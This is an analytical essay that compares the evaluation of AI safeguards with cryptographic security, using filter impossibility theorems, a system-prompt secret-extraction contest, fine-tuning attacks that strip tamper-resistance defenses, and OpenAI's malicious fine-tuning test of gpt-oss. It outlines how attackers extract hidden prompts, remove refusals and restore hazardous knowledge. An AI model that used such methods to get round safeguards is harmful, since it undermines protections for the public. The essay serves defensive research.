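Cryptographers can already prove some things about AI defenses if they assume that harm has been defined. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) ask whether a filter outside the model can always stop harmful requests or answers. Here the filter is the player that has to tell harmful text from harmless text.

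The main result concerns filters on prompts and rests on these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut.
- The filter runs much faster than the model. Otherwise, the developers could use the filter in place of the model.
- The people building the filter can query the model but have no full access to its weights and design.
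- Innocent prompts are varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent prompts, some model will produce harmful answers to prompts from some other source, and no filter of this kind can distinguish those prompts from the innocent ones.

Ball and colleagues also show a limit on filters that check a model's answers, which holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. They assume that an oracle measures how harmful an answer is, but that neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Under this assumption, for any model there is another that runs about as fast and gives answers that are harmful by the oracle's measure, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers.

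Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make a model safe, and that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. Their theorems show only that certain models defeat every such filter, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that flaws which looked artificial have mattered before. In 2016, thieves took over $60 million from the cryptocurrency system Ethereum through a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical. That is a fair reason not to promise that a filter will stop everything, but a company can't infer from it how often its own filter will fail on its own model.

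The theorem doesn't need a definition of harm because its oracle assigns every answer a definite level of harm. A real evaluation has no oracle, so it must rely on experts and AI judges, who disagree, to decide whether a defense has been broken.

### A break that anyone can check

The organizers of a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference on machine-learning security avoided this question by giving the model something harmless to protect, a random six-character string in its system prompt. Defending teams added instructions and filters to keep the model from revealing the string, and attacking teams tried to extract it by chatting with the model. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe the competition in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*.

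An attacker won by submitting the right string and had ten guesses per defense. If the six characters were drawn evenly from digits and upper- and lower-case letters, there were 62⁶, or about 57 billion, strings, so the probability of winning by luck was about one in 5.7 billion. The disputes about harm don't arise here. Judges can't disagree about whether a string is correct, context doesn't change whether it is, and no public source contains the right one. An attacker who extracts the string one character at a time still has to submit all of it. The model's capability after the attack doesn't matter, as long as the string is right.

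The organizers also tested whether each defended model could still do ordinary tasks, which excluded models that refused everything. Teams submitted 72 defenses for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and the organizers accepted 44. Attackers then held 137,063 chats with the defended models, and 5,461 (about 4%) ended with a correct guess of the secret. Of the 65 attacking teams, 35 extracted at least one secret, and together they extracted the secrets of all 44 defenses.

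Better definitions wouldn't have saved these defenses, because the defenders already knew exactly what they had to protect, a string of only six characters, and still failed. Debenedetti and colleagues expect filters to do worse when they have to block an idea that has no fixed wording, such as help with misinformation.

The result only partly carries over to dangerous knowledge, which differs from a secret string. All three winning defenses used fake secrets as decoys, which made attackers waste guesses until they learned to recognize them. It is much less clear whether decoys would help a model that knows some dangerous chemistry. Many of the other methods, on both sides, were also designed around strings of exactly six characters. A few labels in the published data are unreliable too. For example, when a team pieced a secret together over several chats, only the last chat is labeled successful.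 These errors affect only the count of successful chats, so there is no dispute about whether the defenses broke.

### What a definition did for anonymization

Data anonymization once had the same problem. Governments and companies wanted to publish useful data about people without revealing who they were, mostly by removing names and other obvious details. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* describes how organizations released data on people's film viewing, searches and student records, and how researchers showed that they could identify people in supposedly anonymous releases, including those from Netflix and AOL. Skeptics had warned about this earlier, but organizations took the risk more seriously only after the demonstrations, when nobody could take the data back.

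Each new method had hidden certain details from certain attackers, without any agreed statement of what "anonymous" meant. In the mid-2000s, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues supplied one, called differential privacy. It applies to a procedure *A* that adds random noise when it computes statistics from a dataset. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set *S* of possible results,

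Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S].

Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of a result only by a limited factor. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker who sees the statistics learns very little about whether a particular person is included.

The definition solved several problems that AI safety still has. It holds no matter what else the attacker knows, so the defender doesn't have to guess which other sources are public. It compares the world with and without one person's record, much as an uplift measure would compare the world with and without the model. Nobody has to decide which facts about a person are sensitive. Designers can also prove that a procedure satisfies the definition, while no one can prove the equivalent for refusal training.

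Differential privacy can't provide both perfect anonymity and fully accurate data, because more privacy requires more noise. It also doesn't stop anyone from learning about a group. If the statistics show that smokers die younger, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not she was in the study.

The definition doesn't set a value for ε. Judson and Feigenbaum describe the dispute over the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau set an overall ε of 19.61. That allows a factor of about 330 million. This factor is an upper limit on what all the published statistics together could reveal, and the actual leakage may be far smaller. But critics said the bureau had given up a great deal of accuracy for very little privacy, and some of the arguments went to court.

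A definition for AI defenses would probably require choosing a similar number, such as how much a model may raise an attacker's chance of success. People would disagree about it, and some would want it to be zero, but they would at least be arguing about one published number instead of each using a different judge.

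## How much effort should the attacker be allowed?

An attacker with enough time can break any practical cipher by trying every key. Cryptographers therefore ask how much work a break would take, and they agree to compare it with the work of trying every key. People who test AI safety defenses have no agreed standard of comparison. Each team chooses its own attack budget (the computation, data, queries and time it allows the attacker), so a defense that holds under one team's budget may fail under another's.

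### The cost of trying every key

Designers can't prevent key search. They can only lengthen the key, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The work required for key search is therefore the most security a key of a given length can provide. If someone finds an attack that takes less work, the cipher has a flaw.

NIST used the same measure, the work needed to search for a 128-bit AES key, to set the minimum in its post-quantum competition, although the schemes there have little in common with AES mathematically. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* estimates that this search takes about 2¹⁴³ gates, or elementary logical operations, on an ordinary computer. There are 2¹²⁸ keys, so the estimate allows about 2¹⁵, or 33,000, gates for testing each one. Four higher categories use harder reference tasks, up to searching for a 256-bit AES key, which takes about 2²⁷² gates.

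NIST preferred reference tasks to exact security levels because it expected large uncertainties, especially about future quantum computers. Breaking a scheme must take at least as much computation as the reference task, by every measure that NIST considers relevant in practice. NIST limits queries separately. For an encryption scheme, it assumes that the attacker can get up to 2⁶⁴ messages of her choice decrypted, though it may also consider attacks that need more. An attacker can buy more computers, but each query needs an answer from someone who holds the key, so even cryptographers don't convert queries into an equivalent amount of computation.

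For attacks that rarely work, cryptographers have a convention of dividing the number of operations by the probability of success, as Bernstein explains. An attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations and succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts counts as 2¹⁵⁰ operations.

Nobody could afford to attack at the floor. On its public forum, NIST's post-quantum team used the price of bitcoin-mining machines to estimate that 2¹⁴³ gates would cost about 2⁶⁴ US dollars, or 18 quintillion. Most of that would pay for energy, roughly as much as solar panels covering the earth could collect in 500 years. The team thought this was between a million and ten billion times beyond a nation state's means. An attack a thousand times cheaper would still be impossible to carry out, but it would count as a break, which is how HAWK-512 failed.

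Cryptographers can agree on a floor and still disagree about how close a scheme is to it. Kyber is one of the four schemes NIST chose in 2022, and its designers estimated that attacking the smallest version would take 2¹⁵¹ gates. According to Bernstein, they also said this figure could be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹⁶ in either direction, so the true number could be above or below the floor. Cryptographers also disagree about how much an attack's memory use should count. NIST's team was open to accepting a scheme that could be attacked with fewer than 2¹⁴³ gates if the attack needed more than 2¹⁰⁰ bits of memory.

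In the same forum thread, Patrick Longa defended comparing SIKE with AES by giving the attacker a realistic budget and as much time as necessary. An attacker with a billion dollars and the technology expected in 2040 would need 250 million years to search for an AES key. A member of NIST's team replied that such an attacker would do better to wait for faster computers. He also thought that a new mathematical attack was probably the biggest worry, but hard to quantify. A new mathematical attack broke SIKE in 2022, which made the comparison irrelevant.

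### Steps, examples, queries and dollars

Researchers who fine-tune a model to remove its defenses usually count steps. In each step, the training program shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly, so

examples shown = steps × batch size.

A thousand steps can therefore mean 1,000 examples or 64,000. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists the largest budgets used in ten earlier papers to try to recover hazardous biology knowledge from open-weight models. The table below shows the budget from *Deep Ignorance* and those from five of the ten papers: the TAR paper by Tamirisa and colleagues, the re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues, and papers by Hu, Che and Łucki, each with colleagues. Each column gives a paper's maximum separately, so the maximums in a row may not come from the same run.

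| Paper | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 |

Łucki and colleagues trained for six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, who used 54 times as many examples. We can't say in general which attack was stronger, because new examples teach a model things that more passes over old ones may not. The figures also don't show how much training the researchers needed to break the defense.

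Steps also differ in size. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and raising it takes no extra compute. Too high a rate can ruin the model, so attackers have to search for a good one. It's debatable whether all 40 settings that Hossain and colleagues tried for each attack belong in the budget. The evaluators had to run all of them, but an attacker who reads about the best setting needs only one run. Cryptographers count only the work of running an attack. The figure of 2¹⁰⁸ operations for running the HAWK attack against HAWK-512 leaves out the $100,000 that Anthropic spent on finding it.

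The number of queries matters for a hosted model because the company can close an account that sends too many. It matters much less with open weights, because attackers can run the model themselves. Expert time is even harder to convert into a common measure of effort. People did better than automated search in experiments by Nasr and colleagues, but nobody knows how much more searching would have made up the difference.

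Money could serve as a common unit for an attacker's effort. It works reasonably well for computation but less well for data, because an attacker can't simply buy examples of weapons work. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for a set of hazardous-knowledge tests and accompanying texts, which its makers had kept fairly harmless. They expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble, since few people have the expertise. Casper and colleagues list the competing measures of effort among the field's open problems and consider it unclear how much of an obstacle data would be.

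The confusion between examples and steps affects a comparison that researchers often use to show that designers claim too much. Casper and colleagues report that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers find that the best defenses last only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps. But 10,000 examples take only 625 steps in batches of 16, so the claim and the outside result could describe attacks of the same length. Designers probably do overestimate their defenses, since Qi and colleagues broke TAR and RepNoise using the designers' own code, but it's much harder to say by how much.

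### Ten thousand steps against a model that never learned

*Deep Ignorance* tests leaving dangerous texts out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and, for the filtered models, dropped every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training set. In a less strict version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let some back in. Even the most compute-intensive filtering they tried added less than 1% to the training computation.

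On multiple-choice questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones 34% to 35%, where guessing gives 25%. In a harder format that presents each answer separately, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered ones scored close to chance. Filtering hardly changed average scores on general knowledge and reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers, including some that the makers of the test had used to write its questions. The longest attack went through the papers twice, in 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much training as models with the best defenses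 that developers add after training. The main one was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing dangerous.

Filtering was a weaker defense when attackers put the information in the prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about a scientific abstract supplied this way, much as the unfiltered model could. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

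The 10,000-step figure is the designers' own result, and outsiders still have to test it. They can, because O'Brien and colleagues released the models and code. The fine-tuning runs all used the same learning rate, and the designers think other attacks would probably work better. They also don't consider 10,000 steps very many, since they think an attacker who can manage 100 almost certainly has the equipment and skill for thousands more. They suggest that the real obstacle may be finding good training data.

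### What happens when the attacker keeps training

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined how longer training affects defenses that developers apply to a finished model. They surveyed fifteen of these defenses and sorted them by their intended effect on an attack. Twelve are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three let it learn but try to make the training destroy its general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

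Several of the fifteen rehearse the attack during the defender's own training, as TAR does. The defender looks for weights θ that make the following sum small:

L(θ) + λR(θ′).

*L* measures how badly the released model behaves, counting both unsafe answers and lost ability. θ′ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, *R* penalizes whatever the defender doesn't want to see at that point, and λ sets how much the penalty matters. Some defenses simulate a single step of harmful training and others a short series, but the formula doesn't cover what happens after the simulation ends. Zloczower and colleagues find a similar limit in the remaining defenses. For example, some protect only against changes to the model up to a certain size, which a long attack can exceed.

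To test this, they applied six of the defenses to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. Each run made three passes through the examples in batches of eight, for a total of 3,375 steps. They measured harmfulness at 21 points along the way, on a scale from 0 to 1, and general ability as the share of correct answers to 600 questions.

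Zloczower and colleagues found that all 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they had started with. That count includes an increase of only 0.022, but the average increase was 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527 after three passes, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

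Other models gave more varied results, as these runs at the highest learning rate show.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | Rose from 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | Fell from 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen 3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | Fell from 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | Fell from 0.425 to 0.378 |

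The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. VAA did much better. On Qwen 3, the attacker ended up with a model that had lost nearly half of its ability, and on Zephyr, the defense held at every learning rate. But VAA lowered Zephyr's ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, so developers who used it would have released a much worse model.

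Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, with a single set of examples. They also adapted one of the six defenses from its original purpose of removing biology knowledge, so its failure is weak evidence against its designers' claims. None of the fifteen defenses works by filtering the training data from the start, so the results don't contradict *Deep Ignorance*. The results also don't show whether VAA would protect Zephyr in a longer attack, because the attack tested was also limited, to three passes.

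### Choosing second

Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defender is at a disadvantage because they have to finish the defense before releasing the weights, while the attacker can study the weights and then decide how long to train. If the defender has prepared for 1,000 steps, the attacker can take 2,000, so a defense that depends on the defender training more than the attacker will eventually fail.

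In related advice about image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues said in 2019 that evaluators should double the number of iterations in an attack and check that it doesn't become more successful. They saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. More iterations eventually stop helping because the attacker can change pixels only within set limits. Fine-tuning attackers have no such limits, and with enough new material they can keep teaching the model.

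A cipher's designer also moves first, and the attacker also decides afterwards how much effort to spend. The designer can still win because a longer key adds far more work for the attacker than for the user. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit AES key multiplies the work of key search by a factor of 2¹²⁸, while encryption needs 14 rounds instead of 10. A defender who rehearses attacks has no comparable advantage, because preparing for an attack twice as long means simulating it again and again during training, while the attacker carries out the real one once.

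Data filtering comes closer, because it takes the developer very little effort and leaves the attacker to find the missing material. But a developer can't keep strengthening it the way one can lengthen a key, because once all the texts on a subject are gone, there is nothing more to remove.

### Is delay worth having?

Because the attacker moves after the defender, a determined attacker will probably win eventually. A defense may still be worthwhile if it discourages less determined attackers or holds long enough for others to prepare. This is all that Casper and colleagues expect from tamper resistance. Some attackers are only exploring and give up after an afternoon, and they may be far more common than experts with a laboratory.

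How much the delay is worth depends on what it costs the attacker, and computation costs little. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 chip-hours, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

It also matters how many attackers have to make the effort. Searching for an AES key reveals one key, and the attacker has to start again for the next user. NIST lists it as desirable that attacking many keys at once should bring no advantage. But a person who strips the defense from an open-weight model can upload the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. For a popular model, the defense therefore delays the first capable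 attacker who is willing to share the result, and protects very little after that.

The defender's position also weakens over time, as it does in the argument over SIKE. An attacker who can't afford enough computation today can keep the weights and try again when computation is cheaper or someone publishes a better method. A delay is most useful if the danger is temporary, for example while a software company repairs flaws that the model could help exploit. It's less useful for knowledge about pathogens, which will still be dangerous in ten years.

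### Is there an equivalent of key search?

Key search is a good benchmark for an attacker's effort because it works against every cipher. For a model's dangerous knowledge, the closest equivalents are training a new model that has it, using a model that someone else left unprotected, and learning the subject from public texts. No defense can prevent any of these, so an attack that takes more effort than the easiest of them gains the attacker little.

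Training a model from scratch is the easiest to calculate. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 15,632 hours on Nvidia H100 chips and 550 billion tokens to train one of their models. They don't compare this with their attack, but their figures allow it. Treating the two types of chip as equal, simple arithmetic gives

chip time: (17 × 2) / 15,632 ≈ 1/460,

tokens: 305 million / 550 billion ≈ 1/1,800.

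In cryptographers' terms, the largest attack fell about 9 bits short of the yardstick by one measure and 11 bits short by the other. The defense might fail anywhere between that attack and the yardstick. An evaluator could afford to test the whole range, because 15,632 chip-hours would cost about $47,000 at the same assumed price. But reaching 550 billion tokens with the same papers would require going through them about 3,600 times, which nobody would expect to help. An attacker also has no reason to pay to retrain the whole model, because the released one can already write and reason.

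A fairer comparison would be the amount of training needed to teach only the dangerous subject to an otherwise similar model trained without it. If a developer claims to have removed that knowledge from a finished model, restoring it should take just as much training. Evaluators could run the same attack on both models, with the same examples and settings, so they wouldn't need to convert training steps into dollars. Circuit breaking fails this test because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood over ten times as much training, which suggests that the circuit-breaking models still contained much of the knowledge.

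The test requires an expensive second model, and it doesn't work for refusals, because a model that nobody trained to refuse already complies, so the baseline effort is zero. A more basic problem is that passing may not mean much. An AES key search costs 18 quintillion dollars, so a scheme that is as hard to break as that is safe from everyone. Teaching a model a subject might take a few hundred dollars and a collection of papers, in which case even removing the knowledge perfectly would be a modest obstacle.

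Using an unprotected model often takes much less effort than attacking a protected one. On the full set of biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues measured 40% to 41% for their filtered models, 53% for the unfiltered one and 67% for OLMo 2, an open-weight model of similar size that anyone can download. Someone who wanted this knowledge would have no reason to attack the filtered models. This shows that the value of a defense depends on what other developers release, whereas publishing a worse cipher doesn't weaken AES. It doesn't make filtering a bad defense, since the experiment was meant to test the method.

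By the same standard, a defense on a very capable model would have to last for months. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If a developer released a defended model as capable as the best closed ones, its defense would have to last about that long, until an unprotected rival caught up. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' next release as a reason not to bother with a defense.

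Learning from public texts is the most direct counterpart to key search, and the hardest to measure. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a filtered model can answer dangerous questions by searching the web, people could use the search tool themselves, so the model adds little. How much it adds depends on the person, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, experts find answers in their field more effectively than others do. They add that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models.

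None of these measures gives a single number like 2¹⁴³, but NIST didn't require exact numbers either. AI evaluators could use broad categories defined by reference tasks. The lowest would contain defenses that cost less to remove than an equally capable unprotected model costs to obtain and run. Defenses in a higher category would force an attacker to supply as much material and training as it takes to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. To categorize a defense, evaluators would have to continue the attack's training past the point where the defense's designers stopped, and run the same attack on an undefended copy of the model.

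## Can releasing a defense do harm that releasing a cipher cannot?

An attacker who breaks an AI defense may end up with a dangerous model, and a cipher competition carries no such risk. HAWK was still a candidate when the attack on it appeared, so its designers could withdraw it before anyone depended on it. A developer can stop offering an open-weight model, but people who already have copies can keep using and sharing them. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. When they wrote, people were downloading it over three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

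A defense for open weights therefore has to survive every attack that anyone tries for as long as the model is worth misusing. If the chance that someone breaks it in a given year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of a break within *n* years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is 20% (an invented figure), the chance is 67% after five years. The same calculation applies to a cipher in use, but after a break its users can switch to another cipher to protect later messages.

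### The capability, the attack method and false confidence

The most obvious danger is the capability itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI was already treating its hosted model ChatGPT Agent as High. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, open models of similar ability would have been expected between early 2026 and summer 2026. However, OpenAI's decision to treat a model as High is weaker evidence of this capability than seeing a novice succeed with the model.

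Some misuse has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Researchers have also found language models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as evidence of safety, because the models keep improving.

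A published attack can also do harm even if the model it was tested on is harmless. Different models tend to share weaknesses, so a method that works on a research model may work on one that people use. The owner of a hosted model can respond, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. But if several open-weight models use the same defense, a paper that explains how to remove it from one may help attackers remove it from the others, and the developers can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

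Attackers used to need some skill to turn such a paper into a working attack. *Tamper-resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents reduce the skill needed, because an attacker whose model can do the engineering mainly has to pay for it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly argues that language models can help remove safeguards from specialized biological models. So a paper that only experts could use when it was published may later become useful to many more people.

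The third harm is false confidence. Wallace and colleagues criticize developers of open-weight models for estimating harm from how often the released version refuses unsafe requests. That rate is a poor guide to what the model will do after an attacker retrains it. People can also remove a defense without noticing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes weakened its safeguards, and say that standard tests often miss the change.

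A public challenge could add to this confidence if nobody reports a break, even though an attacker who wants to use the model has good reason to keep a break secret. An intelligence agency that breaks a candidate cipher also has good reason to stay quiet until people adopt it. But the cipher's users can still switch when the break becomes known, whereas a developer who trusted an AI defense may by then have released a much more capable model with it.

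### Kaufman's contrast and Marks's question

Computer security researchers have long published flaws, often with good results. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who had worked in biosecurity for about a year, argued in *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023) that the same habits would be dangerous in biology. In computer security, good practice is to attack any new system, follow up every hint of a flaw, and publish the details after giving the vendor time to fix it, typically about 90 days. In biosecurity, people discourage each other from searching for new dangers and stay quiet about the ones they find.

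Kaufman traces the difference to what happens after someone finds a flaw. In software, the vendor can fix it, other programmers can learn to avoid it, and users usually have reasonably cheap ways to protect themselves. But biology has "no vendor", a fix for one specific danger can take years, a general fix may be impossible, and other protection may be extremely expensive.

To explain biosecurity's caution to programmers, Kaufman imagines a world in which computer security never developed. Cars and surgical robots run on software full of old flaws. Its authors have moved on, and nobody remembers how it works. The few people who could cause a disaster are occupied with other things. If someone brought modern disclosure practices into that world, attackers would learn about the flaws long before anyone could fix them.

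Kaufman dislikes this conclusion. He thinks people could make faster progress if they could discuss their worst fears openly. In *Public Weights?*, he also regrets that people may be able to use language models only through a few cautious organizations. But he thinks avoiding that outcome would risk widespread destruction unless someone finds safeguards that users can't easily remove.

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, started from cryptography instead. In *Thoughts on open source AI* (2023), he described how Google handled its attack on SHA-1, a widely used function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint. Google announced the attack but left out the details others would need to repeat it, giving users 90 days to stop relying on SHA-1. Marks proposed a similar procedure for open-weight models. Evaluators would find out what new harm a model could do, including after fine-tuning, and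 tell the people who could prepare for it. Those people might need to build better detectors for fraudulent emails, or require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The developer could release the model once these preparations were in place.

A person who finds a flaw in a cipher can set a deadline, but Marks made an important change to this procedure and would not let an AI developer set one. If it took ten years to protect people against something the model could do, the developer would have to wait ten years. In a footnote, he considered whether the threats from open models are more like biological threats, which would make biosecurity the better guide. He only half endorsed his proposal, mainly because he doubted that evaluators could foresee all the harms.

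The answer to Marks's question depends on who can make the repair.

| Where the flaw is | Who can repair it | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate cipher | Its designers, who can also withdraw it | Nothing, because nobody relies on it yet |
| Software in use | The vendor | Machines without the update |
| Hosted model's defense | The company that runs the model | Whatever attackers obtained before the repair |
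| Open-weight model's defense | Nobody, for existing copies | Whatever the model can help attackers do |
| Protection against a pathogen | Many institutions, often over years | People without immunity or treatment |

A broken defense on an open-weight model resembles the biological case because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. If it is good at finding software flaws, a delay before release gives vendors time to repair their products. If it is good at designing pathogens, neither the model nor its targets' vulnerability can be fixed quickly.

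Even software may be a less reassuring example than it was in 2023. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Kaufman argues that AI is undermining two ways of handling flaws. One is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to publish a fix. The other, which developers of the Linux operating system often prefer, is to fix a flaw immediately without drawing attention to it, hoping that attackers won't notice the fix among all the other changes.

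Marks's readers objected that his proposal would amount to a ban on open models, because there are too many possible harms to rule out for anyone ever to certify a model as ready, and nobody would have much reason to try. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* favors a fixed waiting period, so that special interests can't delay a release forever. That would probably work well enough for software, but protection against a pathogen might be far from ready when the period ended.

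### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more general way to decide when to publish. They were responding to the argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that security through obscurity doesn't work. Two master's students published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

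Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were too quick to assume that AI resembled software. They proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders also depends on whether more people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

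A lock can fail this last condition as badly as a virus. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which would have meant changing locks all over the world. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, although he had followed the usual practice in his field.

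AI misuse often exploits habits that are just as hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They count only effects on misuse, so publication could still be worthwhile for other reasons. They also list cryptography among the more secretive fields, which fits government codebreaking much better than NIST's competitions.

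Releasing a defense can help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, partly so that others could use it to detect such articles. When the team removed the articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same and publish only the articles that passed. Attackers can also practice on a published filter until they find a request that gets through. If a company uses the same filter for its hosted model, the company will see only the attempt that works.

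Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. A scientific idea mainly helps skilled researchers, code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

A defense released for outsiders to attack comes with a description, code and model weights, and it may be better to separate these. The description and code may help other defenders a great deal. The weights of a dangerous model mostly help an attacker who can fine-tune a model but can't afford to train one. Outsiders need a defended model to attack, but it may not have to be a dangerous one.

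### OpenAI's private test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tested what would happen if the model's defense failed. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is about 10,000 times the estimated cost of the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They then carried out the attack on a nearly finished version of the larger gpt-oss model, using OpenAI's own training methods.

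They first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they let it search the web and trained it on specialist questions and on finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cyberattacks, they trained it on hacking exercises.

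In biology, the fine-tuned model scored above human experts on one set of written questions, which the released version had refused to answer. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the team had trained it specifically for this. It beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model that could also search the web. Wallace and colleagues judged it weaker than o3 across biology and cyberattacks together.

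Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not advance them much. OpenAI released the model partly for this reason. It withheld the maliciously fine-tuned weights and published only a general description of the training. The researchers thought the benefits of being open about their method outweighed the help this description would give attackers.

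This reverses the order of a release for attack, in which outsiders find out whether a defense works after everyone has the model. OpenAI assumed the worst and never had to trust its refusal training. Its reasoning can be written as

added harm = Pr[defense fails] × (harm with the model − harm with what attackers already have).

Attackers broke 34 of the 36 defenses in the re-evaluations described earlier. If a defense is that likely to fail, it hardly affects the result, and a developer should release the model only if releasing it without a defense would also be acceptable.

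The private test also has weaknesses. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI made the decision under its own rules, without outside oversight. SecureBio's involvement only partly addresses this objection, because outsiders can't repeat the training without OpenAI's methods and data. The result may also become outdated when someone invents a better attack than those of 2025.

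### Does only the added risk count?

The argument for comparing a model with those already available is that withholding it protects nobody if attackers can already download something equally dangerous, and deprives honest researchers of a model to study. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little after releasing open weights. They note that they didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. That would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

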